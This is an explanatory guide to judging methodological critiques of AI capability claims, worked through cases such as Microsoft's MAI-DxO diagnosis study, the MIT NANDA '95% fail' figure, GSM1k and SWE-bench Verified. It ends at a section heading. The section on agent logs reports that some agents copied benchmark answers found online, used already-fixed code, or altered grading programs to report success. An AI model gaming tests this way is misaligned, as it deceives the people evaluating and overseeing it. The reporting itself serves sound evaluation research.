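# How to tell valid critiques of AI capability claims from mistaken ones

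## What an AI capability claim says and what a critique disputes

An AI capability claim is a statement that an AI system can or cannot do a kind of task under stated conditions. Companies make such claims when they release a model, academics make them in papers, and sceptics make them, usually about what AI cannot do. Most are based on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. A methodological critique is an objection to how somebody tested a claim or inferred it from the test. For example, "The doctors in that study could not look anything up" is a critique because one can check it and work out its consequences, whereas "Language models do not really understand medicine" is a rival opinion about AI.

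In June 2025 Microsoft announced a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that it correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while a group of experienced physicians averaged 20%. According to Mind Matters (2025), a doctor named Dominic Ng objected on X that Microsoft had used solved cases and no real patients, and had not let the physicians consult the internet, colleagues or books.

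Ng had the facts about the doctors right, and Microsoft's King and Nori had already disclosed that the clinicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or AI tools. For a year, nobody could say how much this weakened the claim. In October 2026, Microsoft's researchers published a new comparison in *Science*. According to International Business Times' *A New Microsoft AI Diagnosed 83% Of Complex Medical Cases* (2026), general physicians got 22% of the cases right without reference materials and 36% with them, against 83% for the AI system. Access to references closed 14 points of a 61-point gap. That is a large correction to the headline claim, but the AI system still diagnosed about 2.3 times as many cases correctly as the doctors, down from about 3.8 times.

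### The steps from a test to an ability

Several steps lead from a test to a claim like "the AI diagnoses better than doctors", and any of them can go wrong even if the others are sound. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the parts of an evaluation, including the system and its operating conditions, the task, the prompts, the evaluator, the metric and the baseline. An argument built from these parts starts with a system, given certain tools, attempting chosen tasks. Somebody scores the attempts and compares the scores with those of people or other systems. Somebody then generalises the result to a wider ability.

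In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the technical paper behind Microsoft's first announcement, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 consecutive published cases into interactive exercises. The doctor or the AI starts from a summary of two or three sentences, asks questions and orders tests, then commits to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file releases each finding only on request. A second language model marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a mark of 4 or more counts as correct. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors with different jobs. The 85.5% came from OpenAI's o3 model, with several panels working in parallel and a further panel choosing among their answers. The human doctors were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience.

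Each step attracts its own kind of objection.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the data a system learned from. An objection of this kind disputes the tasks: the journal had published most of the cases long before the test, so the models may have remembered the answers instead of working them out. This is one way to read Ng's complaint about solved cases. Nori and colleagues had anticipated it and kept the 56 most recent cases aside as a held-out test, meaning one whose questions stay hidden from the developers and out of the training data, and they found comparable accuracy there. (Their separation was good but imperfect, since most of the 56 cases, though not all, appeared after the models' training data ended.)

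Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a system to bring out what it can do. Critics most often raise poor elicitation against claims of failure. A tester who reports that a model cannot diagnose hard cases, for example, may have prompted it badly. Better elicitation can make a considerable difference, and in Microsoft's test the panel method raised the accuracy of off-the-shelf models by an average of 11 percentage points. Critics can also object that a claim of success depends on elicitation that ordinary users don't get, since a patient who types symptoms into an ordinary chatbot does not get several panels of simulated doctors.

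A scoring objection disputes how the answers were marked. In Microsoft's test, o3 marked diagnoses that it had helped to produce. Carro and colleagues advise against this because language models tend to favour output from models in their own family.

Sampling error is the part of a result that comes from which cases or people the testers happened to draw. UpToDate, a clinical reference service with a commercial interest, raised it against a 2026 comparison of medical AI; Spichak (2026) quoted the company's complaint about a "limited, non-reproducible sample". The standard error of a simple percentage is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the score and n the number of cases, so a score of 85.5% on 304 cases carries an uncertainty of about 4 points either way at the usual 95% level. That is too small to explain the gap between 85.5% and the 20% that doctors scored, but it matters for smaller differences.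 A single panel of simulated doctors scored 81.9% against 78.6% for plain o3, and Nori and colleagues did not find that gain in accuracy statistically significant.

The human baseline is the performance of people on the same tasks, measured for comparison with the AI's score. Ng's point about books and colleagues is an objection to the human baseline. The researchers had a defensible reason for the restriction, because the original cases are online and a doctor with a search engine could have looked up the answer.

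Finally, a critic making a generalisation objection accepts the score but disputes the wider ability that people infer from it. For example, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) noted that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. Such objections are based on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls it a foundational concept of measurement science and criticises how little attention it has had in AI evaluation.

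### Why a score is evidence only given assumptions

It is tempting to treat a score as a direct reading, like a temperature. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is an inference, and that the inference presupposes some theory of what being capable at a task consists in. Their starting point is the oldest model in educational testing, which most AI evaluations adopt without saying so:

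φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ is the true ability, and ε is random error. The model assumes that the error averages out to zero and has no connection with ability. For a human examinee who misreads a question now and then, this is tolerable. For a language model it often fails, because changes that look irrelevant can shift performance systematically. Jo and Wilson therefore add terms for each question i:

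φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

The term s(xᵢ) is the effect of the question's wording, r(h) is the effect of settings such as how randomly the model chooses words, and g(c) is the effect of context such as standing instructions. A benchmark normally has one wording per question, and the same few people write all the questions. Its average score therefore mixes ability with the effect of their style, and adding more questions in the same style won't separate the two.

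To test how much this matters, they gave seven small open models eight kinds of short task, such as picking a rhyming word or spotting a sarcastic sentence, and compared accuracy on the original wording with average accuracy over 20 rewordings. The two differed by up to 15 percentage points. The direction varied from model to model, and on one task two pairs of models swapped ranks. The shifts were generally smaller for GPT-4.1 and a smaller version of it, roughly 0 to 8 points on a film recommendation task. None of these models is near the current frontier, so the 15-point figure may not apply to a 2026 model. A shift of that size could reverse the order of two models five points apart, but most of the 47-point gap between MAI-DxO and doctors with references would remain.

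Averaging also assumes that every question is equally informative about a system's ability. Item response theory, the statistical method behind many modern school tests, gives more weight to success on harder or more revealing questions, so two systems with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates. The two methods measure different things, and a critic's preference for one does not make the other wrong.

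In *The Evaluation Trap*, Kalaitzidis (2026) goes further. He calls the step from benchmark performance to a broader capability the "transferability assumption", and argues that a benchmark that records only outcomes cannot distinguish a system with the real capacity from one that reaches the same answers in another way. This objection is serious if the claim is that a system reasons as a physician does. If the claim is only that its diagnoses are more often right on a certain kind of case, how it reaches them matters only to the extent that the method might fail on other cases, which researchers can test.

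### Five verdicts

A critique can be accurate without refuting the claim it disputes, so it isn't enough to ask whether the critic is right. There are five possible verdicts, and the Microsoft case includes an example of each.

1. The critique is correct and overturns the claim. Fortune (2025) reported that the tool diagnosed cases four times as accurately as physicians. Read as a statement about physicians who work as they normally do, that does not survive Ng's objection, since references alone bring the ratio down to about 2.3.
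2. The critique is correct but too small to matter. The same objection, aimed at the narrower claim that the system outperforms individual generalists on these cases, accounts for less than a quarter of the gap.
3. The critique is correct only about what the result means. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that none of their cases involved a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system finds disease where there is none. The score on hard cases is unaffected. It just gives little guidance about a Tuesday morning in a general practice.
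4. The critique is mistaken. Suppose a critic says that o3, as the marker, inflated the marks of the o3-based system. Physicians at Microsoft regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors'. They disagreed with the automated marker five times in all, and in four of those the marker had been too strict. An outside regrading would be better evidence, but the available evidence runs against the charge.
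5. The critique is unresolved. In hospitals, specialists or teams handle cases as hard as these, and Microsoft compared its system with neither, an objection that 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, attributes to the technology site TechCrunch. Specialists might close the gap or they might not. Without a measurement, both the critic who assumes they would and the defender who assumes they would not are guessing.

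The first two verdicts concern the same objection, so a verdict depends on the claim as well as the critique. A reader can't reach a verdict without first establishing the claim's exact wording. Much of the disagreement over AI results seems to arise because one side defends the narrow claim while the other attacks the broad one.

### Why a true flaw does not make a claim false

A flaw in a test weakens the test's support for a claim, but it is not evidence for the opposite claim. If the only study reporting that a system can do something turns out to be worthless, it makes sense to return to what we had reason to believe before the study, which may well have been that the system could probably do it.

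A flaw can raise or lower a result, and critics do not always work out which. In Microsoft's headline comparison, the AI's 85.5% comes from all 304 cases, while the doctors attempted only the 56 most recent. Testing both sides on the same cases would probably have widened the gap, because Nori and colleagues report that the AI systems tended to do better on the 56 than on the full set. So this flaw probably worked against the AI, even though it sounds worse than the missing textbooks. The strict automated marker also held scores down, on balance.

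A claim may also have support from other studies. In a study in *Science*, which epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarised, OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks that included real emergency department cases. Microsoft's later work added a set of cases from American emergency admissions, on which, 박 reports, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. That ratio is much smaller than the earlier ratio of four, and the patients were less unusual than those in the earlier journal cases. The doctors' lack of Google was a real flaw, but someone who rejected the whole idea in July 2025 for that reason would have been wrong about the system's ability.

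One serious error is to accept a bad critique, or to give a good one more weight than it deserves. This leads to underclaiming, which means implying that current systems are less capable than the evidence shows. People who underclaim prepare too late for what the systems can do, whether that is a useful second opinion or a dangerous skill. The opposite error is to dismiss a good critique, perhaps because the critic is hostile or has been wrong before. A hospital that took the 2025 result as proof that the system was ready for ordinary patients would not have known how many healthy people the system would send for biopsies.

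Which error does more harm depends on the decision. A clinic choosing software has good reason to fear rejecting a valid critique, while a government asking whether AI could soon help with something dangerous has more to lose from accepting a mistaken one. Neither can protect itself by always believing or always disbelieving critics. The same is true of claims that an AI system has failed, because they depend on the same steps of task, elicitation, scoring, comparison and generalisation. A weak prompt or a faulty answer key can make a model wrongly appear to fail as easily as a leaked question can make it wrongly appear to succeed.

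## Trace the claim and the objection to their sources

Most people hear both a claim and the objection to it second- or third-hand. So the first step in judging them is to find the original versions and write each as one sentence that gives the system, task, conditions, number and date.

For Microsoft's diagnostic system, the claim becomes: "In June 2025 Microsoft reported that MAI-DxO, running on OpenAI's o3, correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 published journal cases, while 21 generalist doctors working without references or colleagues averaged 20% on 56 of them." Ng's objection becomes: "The doctors in Microsoft's 2025 test could not use books, colleagues or the internet, so 20% is lower than they would score in ordinary practice." Reading the two together makes it obvious that Ng's objection applies only to the 20%, not the 85.5%, which is easy to miss in an argument about whether AI "beats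 doctors".

Some claims, such as "AI can't reason", don't specify a system, task or date, so nobody can test them as written. Anyone who attacks or defends such a claim has to supply the missing details, and the two sides often supply different ones.

### What gets lost on the way

A finding usually passes from a paper to a press release, then to a headline, then to posts on social media. Each writer shortens what the last one wrote, and can easily drop the conditions of the test, the size of the effect, or the authors' doubts. METR's widely shared graph of AI time horizons, for example, shows the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time, and a post that leaves out "half the time" makes a far stronger claim.

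In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) examined 80 papers in psychology, economics and general science whose experiments three large projects had tried to repeat. Half did not replicate. By the end of 2019, those papers had received an average of 153 more citations each than the papers that did. UC San Diego's press office, in *A New Replication Crisis*, announced that such papers are "cited 153 times more because their findings are interesting".

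That sentence turns a difference of 153 citations into a ratio of 153 to 1. It also states as fact an explanation that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy offered only as a possibility, while saying they had no evidence about causes. Horizons' *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* then said that the unreliable papers were being cited "up to 300 times more often".

Anyone who opened the paper could have caught the error. Its data contain 20,252 citing papers, about 250 for each of the 80 originals. With half of the originals in each group, a gap of 153 means very roughly 330 citations against 177, or just under twice as many. The statistician Gelman (2024) pointed out the confusion on his blog three years later. The press office was not solely to blame, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had themselves written that papers that replicate "are cited 153 times less".

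### The report behind the 95% figure

An influential AI statistic from 2025 went through similar changes. In *The GenAI Divide*, Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) studied how businesses were faring with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. They worked with NANDA, an MIT project that builds infrastructure for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf). Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Near the top of their summary, they wrote that "95% of organizations are getting zero return".

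The support for this is a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of AI:

| Kind of AI | Investigated | Piloted | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Tools built for a specific task | 60% | 20% | 5% |

The 95% counts every organisation outside the bottom right-hand cell. Of every 100 organisations, 40 had never investigated a task-specific tool, 40 had investigated one without piloting it, and 15 had run a pilot that had not led to a success. Only those 15 had a pilot that could have failed. Of the 20 that ran a pilot, 5 succeeded, or 25%. Wiblin (2026), who presents a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared the headline to saying that 95% of Tinder users have failing marriages when 80% of them have never been on a date.

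Challapally and colleagues also define success in two ways. Beside the chart, they count a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives credited it with a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity, profit and loss, or both. In their appendix, success is "deployment beyond pilot phase with measurable KPIs" (performance targets), with returns measured six months after the pilot. An organisation whose tool broke even or helped a little could fail to meet the first definition, yet the summary would count it among those with "zero return".

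They also didn't treat the two kinds of AI alike. They set chatbots aside because, they said, these mainly improve individual productivity and not profits, yet they counted a task-specific tool as a success if it improved productivity. One lawyer they interviewed had access to a contract-analysis tool that had cost her firm $50,000, but she kept going back to ChatGPT because its drafts were better. Her experience reflects badly on that tool, but it is odd to count it as evidence against generative AI.

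The numbers are also very small. Challapally and colleagues write that the chart comes from individual interviews. If that means the 52 organisations, as Wiblin infers, then 5% is two or three of them. For three out of 52, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 16%. About ten organisations would have run a pilot, and if three of those succeeded, the interval for the success rate among pilots is 7% to 65%. Both intervals assume a random sample, which this was not. The appendix mentions confidence intervals "where applicable", but none appears next to the 5%.

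Another result in the same document is hard to reconcile with the headline. Challapally and colleagues report that tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and tools built in-house about 33%. Any average of those rates must fall between 33% and 67%, which is far above 5% and also above 25%. A table a few lines later gives nearly the same numbers as shares of all deployments, which is a different quantity.

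### How the figure spread

The figure reached a wide audience on 18 August 2025, when Estrada (2025) wrote in *MIT report*, in Fortune's newsletter for finance executives, that 95% of generative AI pilots at companies were failing. The researchers were partly responsible for the shift from organisations to pilots, because they also wrote in their summary, "Just 5% of integrated AI pilots are extracting millions in value".

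Estrada's account also contained new errors. She gave the sample as 150 interviews and 350 surveyed employees, but these are between two and three times the published numbers, and their source is unclear. She described the successful 5% as achieving "rapid revenue acceleration", which matches neither definition above. She also wrote that in-house projects succeed "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but a 33% success rate is about half of 67%.

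Three days later Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025) repeated the inflated sample, as did Tom's Hardware's *95 percent of generative AI implementations in enterprise have no measurable impact*. Wiblin lists Forbes, Axios, The Hill and Harvard Business Review among the outlets that repeated the result, and says it contributed to a fall in the Nasdaq. In November, LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025) called the data "scant", but kept the figure in its headline and misdated the study's release to September.

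Few people noticed how weak the method was, partly because they couldn't read the report. Sanders recalls in *Why to be Skeptical of the MIT Report Headlines* that the document couldn't be found when the Fortune story ran, and that filling in the request form brought no reply. Days later, the academic Ethan Mollick was still asking on X where to get a copy. Meanwhile, people, including Wiblin, called it "the MIT study" and assumed it was a peer-reviewed paper, which it was not.

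Good criticism appeared early. Kevin Werbach, who chairs the legal studies and business ethics department at the Wharton business school, went through the document in August and found no support for the 95% figure beyond the sentence that states it. But he published this on LinkedIn, where dozens of reposts of the press coverage buried it, according to Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025).

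The researchers' interests got little attention too. They conclude that businesses need AI agents that remember and learn, and they name NANDA among the frameworks that will supply them. Fortune did advise its readers to consider the source, but saw no indication that NANDA had skewed the results. An interest like this is a reason to check the arithmetic, which in this case was wrong regardless of who did it.

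Many readers probably also liked the answer. *Why You Can't Trust Most AI Studies* (Romero, 2025) describes people sharing the 95% figure in August as proof that generative AI was doomed. In October, people just as eagerly shared a Wharton report as proof of the opposite. According to that report, 75% of enterprises were already seeing positive returns. The two findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because a company can have some positive return from AI in general without a marked effect from a custom tool. Readers would need to know what each percentage counted to see this.

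### What the defenders and the critics can fairly claim

Nothing above refutes the narrow claim that, in the first half of 2025, few of the organisations studied had a custom generative AI tool with a clear and lasting effect on the business. Challapally and colleagues also gave caveats that the headlines almost entirely omitted. They labelled their findings preliminary, called the chart's figures "directionally accurate", and warned that six months might be too short to judge complex systems, so they might be understating success.

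Defenders can also point to earlier surveys, as Fortune did. In a 2023 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, 88% of AI pilots never reached production, and S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42% of generative AI pilots. These surveys make it plausible that many pilots disappoint. They cannot confirm the 95% figure, because never reaching production, being abandoned and having no marked effect are three different outcomes, and 42% is far below 95%.

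Commentators who used the 95% figure to argue that AI models are incapable went further than the researchers, who wrote that the divide did not seem to be "driven by model quality" and blamed tools that fitted badly into people's work. Their own survey complicates this explanation, since concerns about the models' output quality ranked second among the barriers to wider use. Taken at face value, the figure is mostly evidence about how companies buy and install software.

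Critics have to meet the same standard, and Wiblin's critique also leaves out some of the source's detail. He proposes that the true headline is that a quarter of custom AI applications "rapidly turn a profit", but the chart counts organisations. A company with ten pilots and one success counts as a success, so the share of pilots that succeeded could be well below a quarter. The interviewers asked how many pilots each organisation had launched and how many were in use at scale, but the authors published no totals. Success also didn't require a profit, because a productivity gain was enough.

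The text introducing Wiblin's episode also says that over 90% of staff at the surveyed companies use chatbots regularly. Challapally and colleagues wrote that workers from over 90% of the companies did so, which could be true if only one person at each company did, although a label on one of their charts contains the same error. The objection about who ran a pilot is still correct, and it overturns the claim that 95% of pilots fail. But the evidence doesn't support replacing that claim with "a quarter of AI projects turn a profit" either.

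### Why criticism and corrections spread unevenly

People look harder for flaws in studies whose conclusions they dislike. *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) describes the classic experiment. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, the experimenters picked 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other that they do not, along with criticisms of each study's method. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states, and the experimenters varied which method came with which conclusion.

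The students rated how well each study was done on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave the same two studies −2.1 and −0.3. Ratings of how convincing the studies were followed the same pattern. Lord and colleagues called this biased assimilation. They also reported that reading the mixed evidence pushed the two groups further apart, an effect known as attitude polarization.

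The first finding has held up much better than the second. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure online with 118 people and got nearly the same lopsided ratings. Supporters rated the quality of the study that agreed with them 3.2 points higher than that of the other study, and opponents 2.8 points higher. But the 1979 experiment had no control condition, because every student saw the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for or against deterrence, both camps moved in the direction of the evidence they had read, so it seems people can complain about a study's method and still learn something from it. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* had earlier found that polarization was real but infrequent.

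Marking down an unwelcome study may be rational. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarization is consistent with evaluating evidence without bias. Someone with good reasons for a belief should be slower to trust a single study that contradicts it. The greater danger is uneven scrutiny. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found in two experiments that people spent longer on arguments that conflicted with their beliefs and made more attempts to refute them. Flaws found this way may be real, but equally bad flaws in studies people agree with go unnoticed because nobody looked for them. *Seeing the same evidence differently*, a June 2026 article in Political Psychology, treats it as well established that people also judge experts by whether the experts' advice suits their existing views.

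A reader can guard against this by asking whether 52 interviews would have seemed like enough if they had produced the opposite headline, "95% of AI pilots succeed".

A correction may not reach the people who repeat the original claim. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that when later papers cited findings that had failed to replicate, only 12% of the citations acknowledged the failure. The citation gap between papers that replicated and papers that didn't remained after the replication results came out. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), von Hippel followed 98 psychology articles and found that a failed replication reduced citations by 5% to 9% relative to a successful one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Fewer than 3% of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication.

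Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, reached a more hopeful conclusion with a larger sample. They took 228 papers that had failed to replicate and compared each one's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier citations. The papers averaged about 21 citations a year instead of the predicted 24, a fall of 14%, and the effect grew with time. Other developments in the field may have caused part of the fall. Clark and colleagues estimate that a study needs about 100 failed papers to have a good chance of detecting the initial drop. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had 40, so their failure to find a change is weak evidence that there was none.

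Economics looks worse. Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer (2025), in *Is economics self-correcting?*, examined replications that the *American Economic Review* published as comments between 2010 and 2020. Other economists rarely cited these comments and kept citing the original papers as before, even when a comment had identified substantive problems. By contrast, *Self-correction in science* reports that retraction, a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper, cuts the paper's citations to less than half in the following years.

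Some of the continued citation is defensible. Carol Ting, whose objections Gelman published, argues that one failed replication does not prove the original finding false, and that sorting papers into "replicable" and "nonreplicable" obscures this. Replicators and original authors surveyed by Ankel-Peters and colleagues often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. All of these studies also count citations by academics, who have professional reasons to keep up with their field. Corrections are probably less likely to reach people who saw a claim once in a newsletter, though citation counts don't measure this.

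An institution can give a correction more force than a lone critic can. In *Assuring an accurate research record*, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in a former student's paper on AI and scientific productivity. The Decoder reported that MIT made the statement in May 2025 because the paper was already shaping public debate without peer review. The NANDA document also shaped public debate without peer review, but the complaints about it concern sampling, arithmetic and wording, which disciplinary committees don't usually handle.

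A claim's popularity is poor evidence that it has survived criticism, so a reader who hasn't heard any objections should search for them by the study's name before assuming there are none. Readers should be equally suspicious of critiques, because a rebuttal can also go beyond its evidence, as one did after Apple's 2025 paper "The Illusion of Thinking".

### A record to fill in

The record below works for any dispute about an AI result. The right-hand column shows it completed for the 95% figure.

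| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim as first met | "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing", Fortune, August 2025 |
| Original source | Challapally and colleagues, July 2025 |
| Claim in one sentence: system, task, conditions, number, date | Of the organisations studied in January–June 2025, about 5% had a task-specific generative AI tool (models unnamed) in use that staff credited with a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit |
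| What the number is a share of | All organisations, including the 80% that never piloted such a tool |
| Authors' own caveats | Figures come from interviews; definitions of success vary; six months may be too short |
| Original critique | Werbach on LinkedIn, August 2025; in more detail, Wiblin, February 2026 |
| Objection in one sentence | Most of the 95% never ran a pilot, so the figure is not a failure rate for pilots, and about a quarter of the organisations that ran one succeeded |
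| Part of the claim it disputes | The step from organisations to pilots; it leaves the 5% alone |
| Still missing | How many pilots each organisation launched, and how many of those succeeded |

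## Check whether the alleged flaw occurred

Once an objection has been stated in one sentence, the next step is to find out whether the alleged flaw occurred or only could have occurred. Critics often treat a possible flaw as an actual one. For example, OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to many of them. That access gave it an opportunity to train on the problems but doesn't show that it did. An opportunity like this is a good reason to look for evidence. What evidence is needed, and who can supply it, depends on the allegation.

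| Allegation | Evidence that would show it | Who could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| The model had seen the questions | A lower score on new questions of equal difficulty | Anyone who can pay for new questions |
| | The model recites questions or answers | Anyone who can use the model |
| | The questions turn up in the training data | Usually only the developer |
| The system took a shortcut, or the marking was wrong | A full record of each attempt | Whoever ran the test |
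| The company published only its best result | A list of every version tested, with scores | The company or the leaderboard's operators |
| People helped, or the system copied existing work | The prompt, the output and the record of the run | The company |

### Whether the model had seen the questions

Developers rarely let outsiders search their training data, but outsiders can write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. A model that memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

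In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. They worked at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and had people write a new set of 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

The comparison is only fair if the new problems are no harder than the old ones, so the researchers checked this in several ways. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and the people picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would have given 20%. Other people, working for 15 minutes on each set, solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones. Two models that predated GSM8k, and so could not have memorised it, did about equally well on both sets.

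Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families dropped at almost every size, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact wording of the old problems tended to drop more, which suggests that they had memorised some of the old problems. The rank correlation was about 0.6, so memorisation probably wasn't the only cause.

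Critics who said that contamination was inflating GSM8k scores were therefore right about some models and wrong about others. Even the models with inflated scores could do arithmetic. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% on the new problems, but it still solved more than half of them. All these models are now obsolete, but comparing scores on public and new problems is still useful. METR has compared results on public and private tasks, and Microsoft did something similar with its 56 most recent medical cases.

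If a model's score does not drop on new questions, either the model never saw the old questions or it saw them but could have solved them anyway. In both cases, the old score was not inflated. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation for the strongest models. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seemed unlikely that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone.

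### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI systems can fix real software bugs. Its tasks use bugs that people had already reported and fixed in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. Automatic tests that the model cannot see then check that the bug is gone and nothing else has broken.

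Some of these tests rejected correct fixes. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three engineers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon reported scores on it with almost every major release. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting these scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI had found two flaws, one that lowered scores and one that could raise them.

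The first flaw was that many tests still rejected correct work. OpenAI took 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems. One test required a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. Another task described one fault, but its tests checked for three.

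The audit found faults in 82 problems, which is 59.4% of the 138 that OpenAI checked but 16% of the full 500. OpenAI chose those 138 because a model did poorly on them. The other 362 may also contain faults, but this audit didn't cover them. If nobody could pass the 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and a model at 81% would have almost no room to improve.

The second flaw was that models had been trained on some of the solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an option, "edit_only", that the task description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced that option.

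OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, over 15 turns, to see what they could recite. GPT-5.2 reproduced one fix exactly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recited details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. Another model checked that GPT-5's questions had not revealed too much.

This shows that leakage occurred, but not how much it raised the scores. OpenAI didn't publish the share of tasks that each model could recite, or compare scores on those tasks with scores on the rest. A model that remembers a fix might also have been able to write it without having seen it. OpenAI's statement that improvements on the benchmark "increasingly reflect" exposure during training may be true, but the published evidence isn't enough to establish it.

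OpenAI's decision to drop the benchmark was still reasonable. A test with a ceiling near 84% and known leaks is a poor way to tell a model that scores 79% from one that scores 81%, but the scores are still good evidence that either model is better than one that scores 30%. A critic who cites OpenAI's announcement to argue that AI systems can't really write software overlooks both that evidence and the fact that the faulty tests lowered the models' scores.

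OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, instead. The same questioning found fewer and milder leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix from memory. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model can benefit from training on an answer without being able to reproduce it.

### What the record of a run can reveal

Finding out how an AI agent reached its answers requires reading its logs, because the final score doesn't show this. The logs record the instructions the agent received, each step it took, and how its work was marked. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which reading the logs revealed misleading scores.

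Some scores were too high. Agents that were supposed to research a question on the web found the benchmark's answers online and copied them. Agents working on SWE-bench found a later version of the code in the project's history, with the bug already fixed. Other agents changed the grading program so that it reported success.

Other scores were too low. A marking error in HCAST, a set of tasks that METR uses, understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, an overly strict rule about numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17%. On a cybersecurity test, the UK's AI Security Institute found that models had refused some tasks and been marked as failing them. Without the logs, a reader might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

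An agent can cheat without raising its score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend counting how often a behaviour occurs in successful and unsuccessful runs. If nearly all the cheating happened in runs that failed anyway, it did little to inflate the result. A critic who cites one striking example from a log should also provide that count.

Their case study shows that logs are useful but have to be read carefully. In τ-Bench Airline, an agent handles customer service for an airline, and a language model plays the customer. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 models on its 50 tasks, using a score that counts a task only if the agent would succeed five times in a row. The average score was 20.8%.

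They then searched the logs for tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones, since this suggests a fault in the task. Two language models read the logs and people checked each task. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty. Nine had official answers that conflicted with the airline's stated policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or marking. Without the faulty tasks, the average score was 40.0%.

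Removing 25 of the 50 tasks raised the agents' success rate from 20.8% to 40.0%, but 20.8% of 50 is 10.4 and 40.0% of 25 is 10, so the agents had passed almost none of the tasks that the researchers removed. This would happen if those tasks were impossible, but also if they were sound and very hard, so the doubling doesn't prove that they were faulty. The list of specific faults is better evidence, as is the fact that a team at Amazon had already flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which are on the list.

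GPT-5 flagged 35 benchmark tasks as flawed and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, but people judged about a third of GPT-5's flags and a quarter of Sonnet's to be wrong. Both models also had instructions to ignore any run marked as a success, so they could only find errors that had lowered scores. If some bad runs were also marked as successes, the 40.0% figure would be too high.

Anyone who runs a test can save the logs, and some leaderboards, including SWE-bench's, now publish them. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some logs, such as protecting test questions or private data, but they could still show those logs to independent evaluators.

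### Whether a company published only its best result

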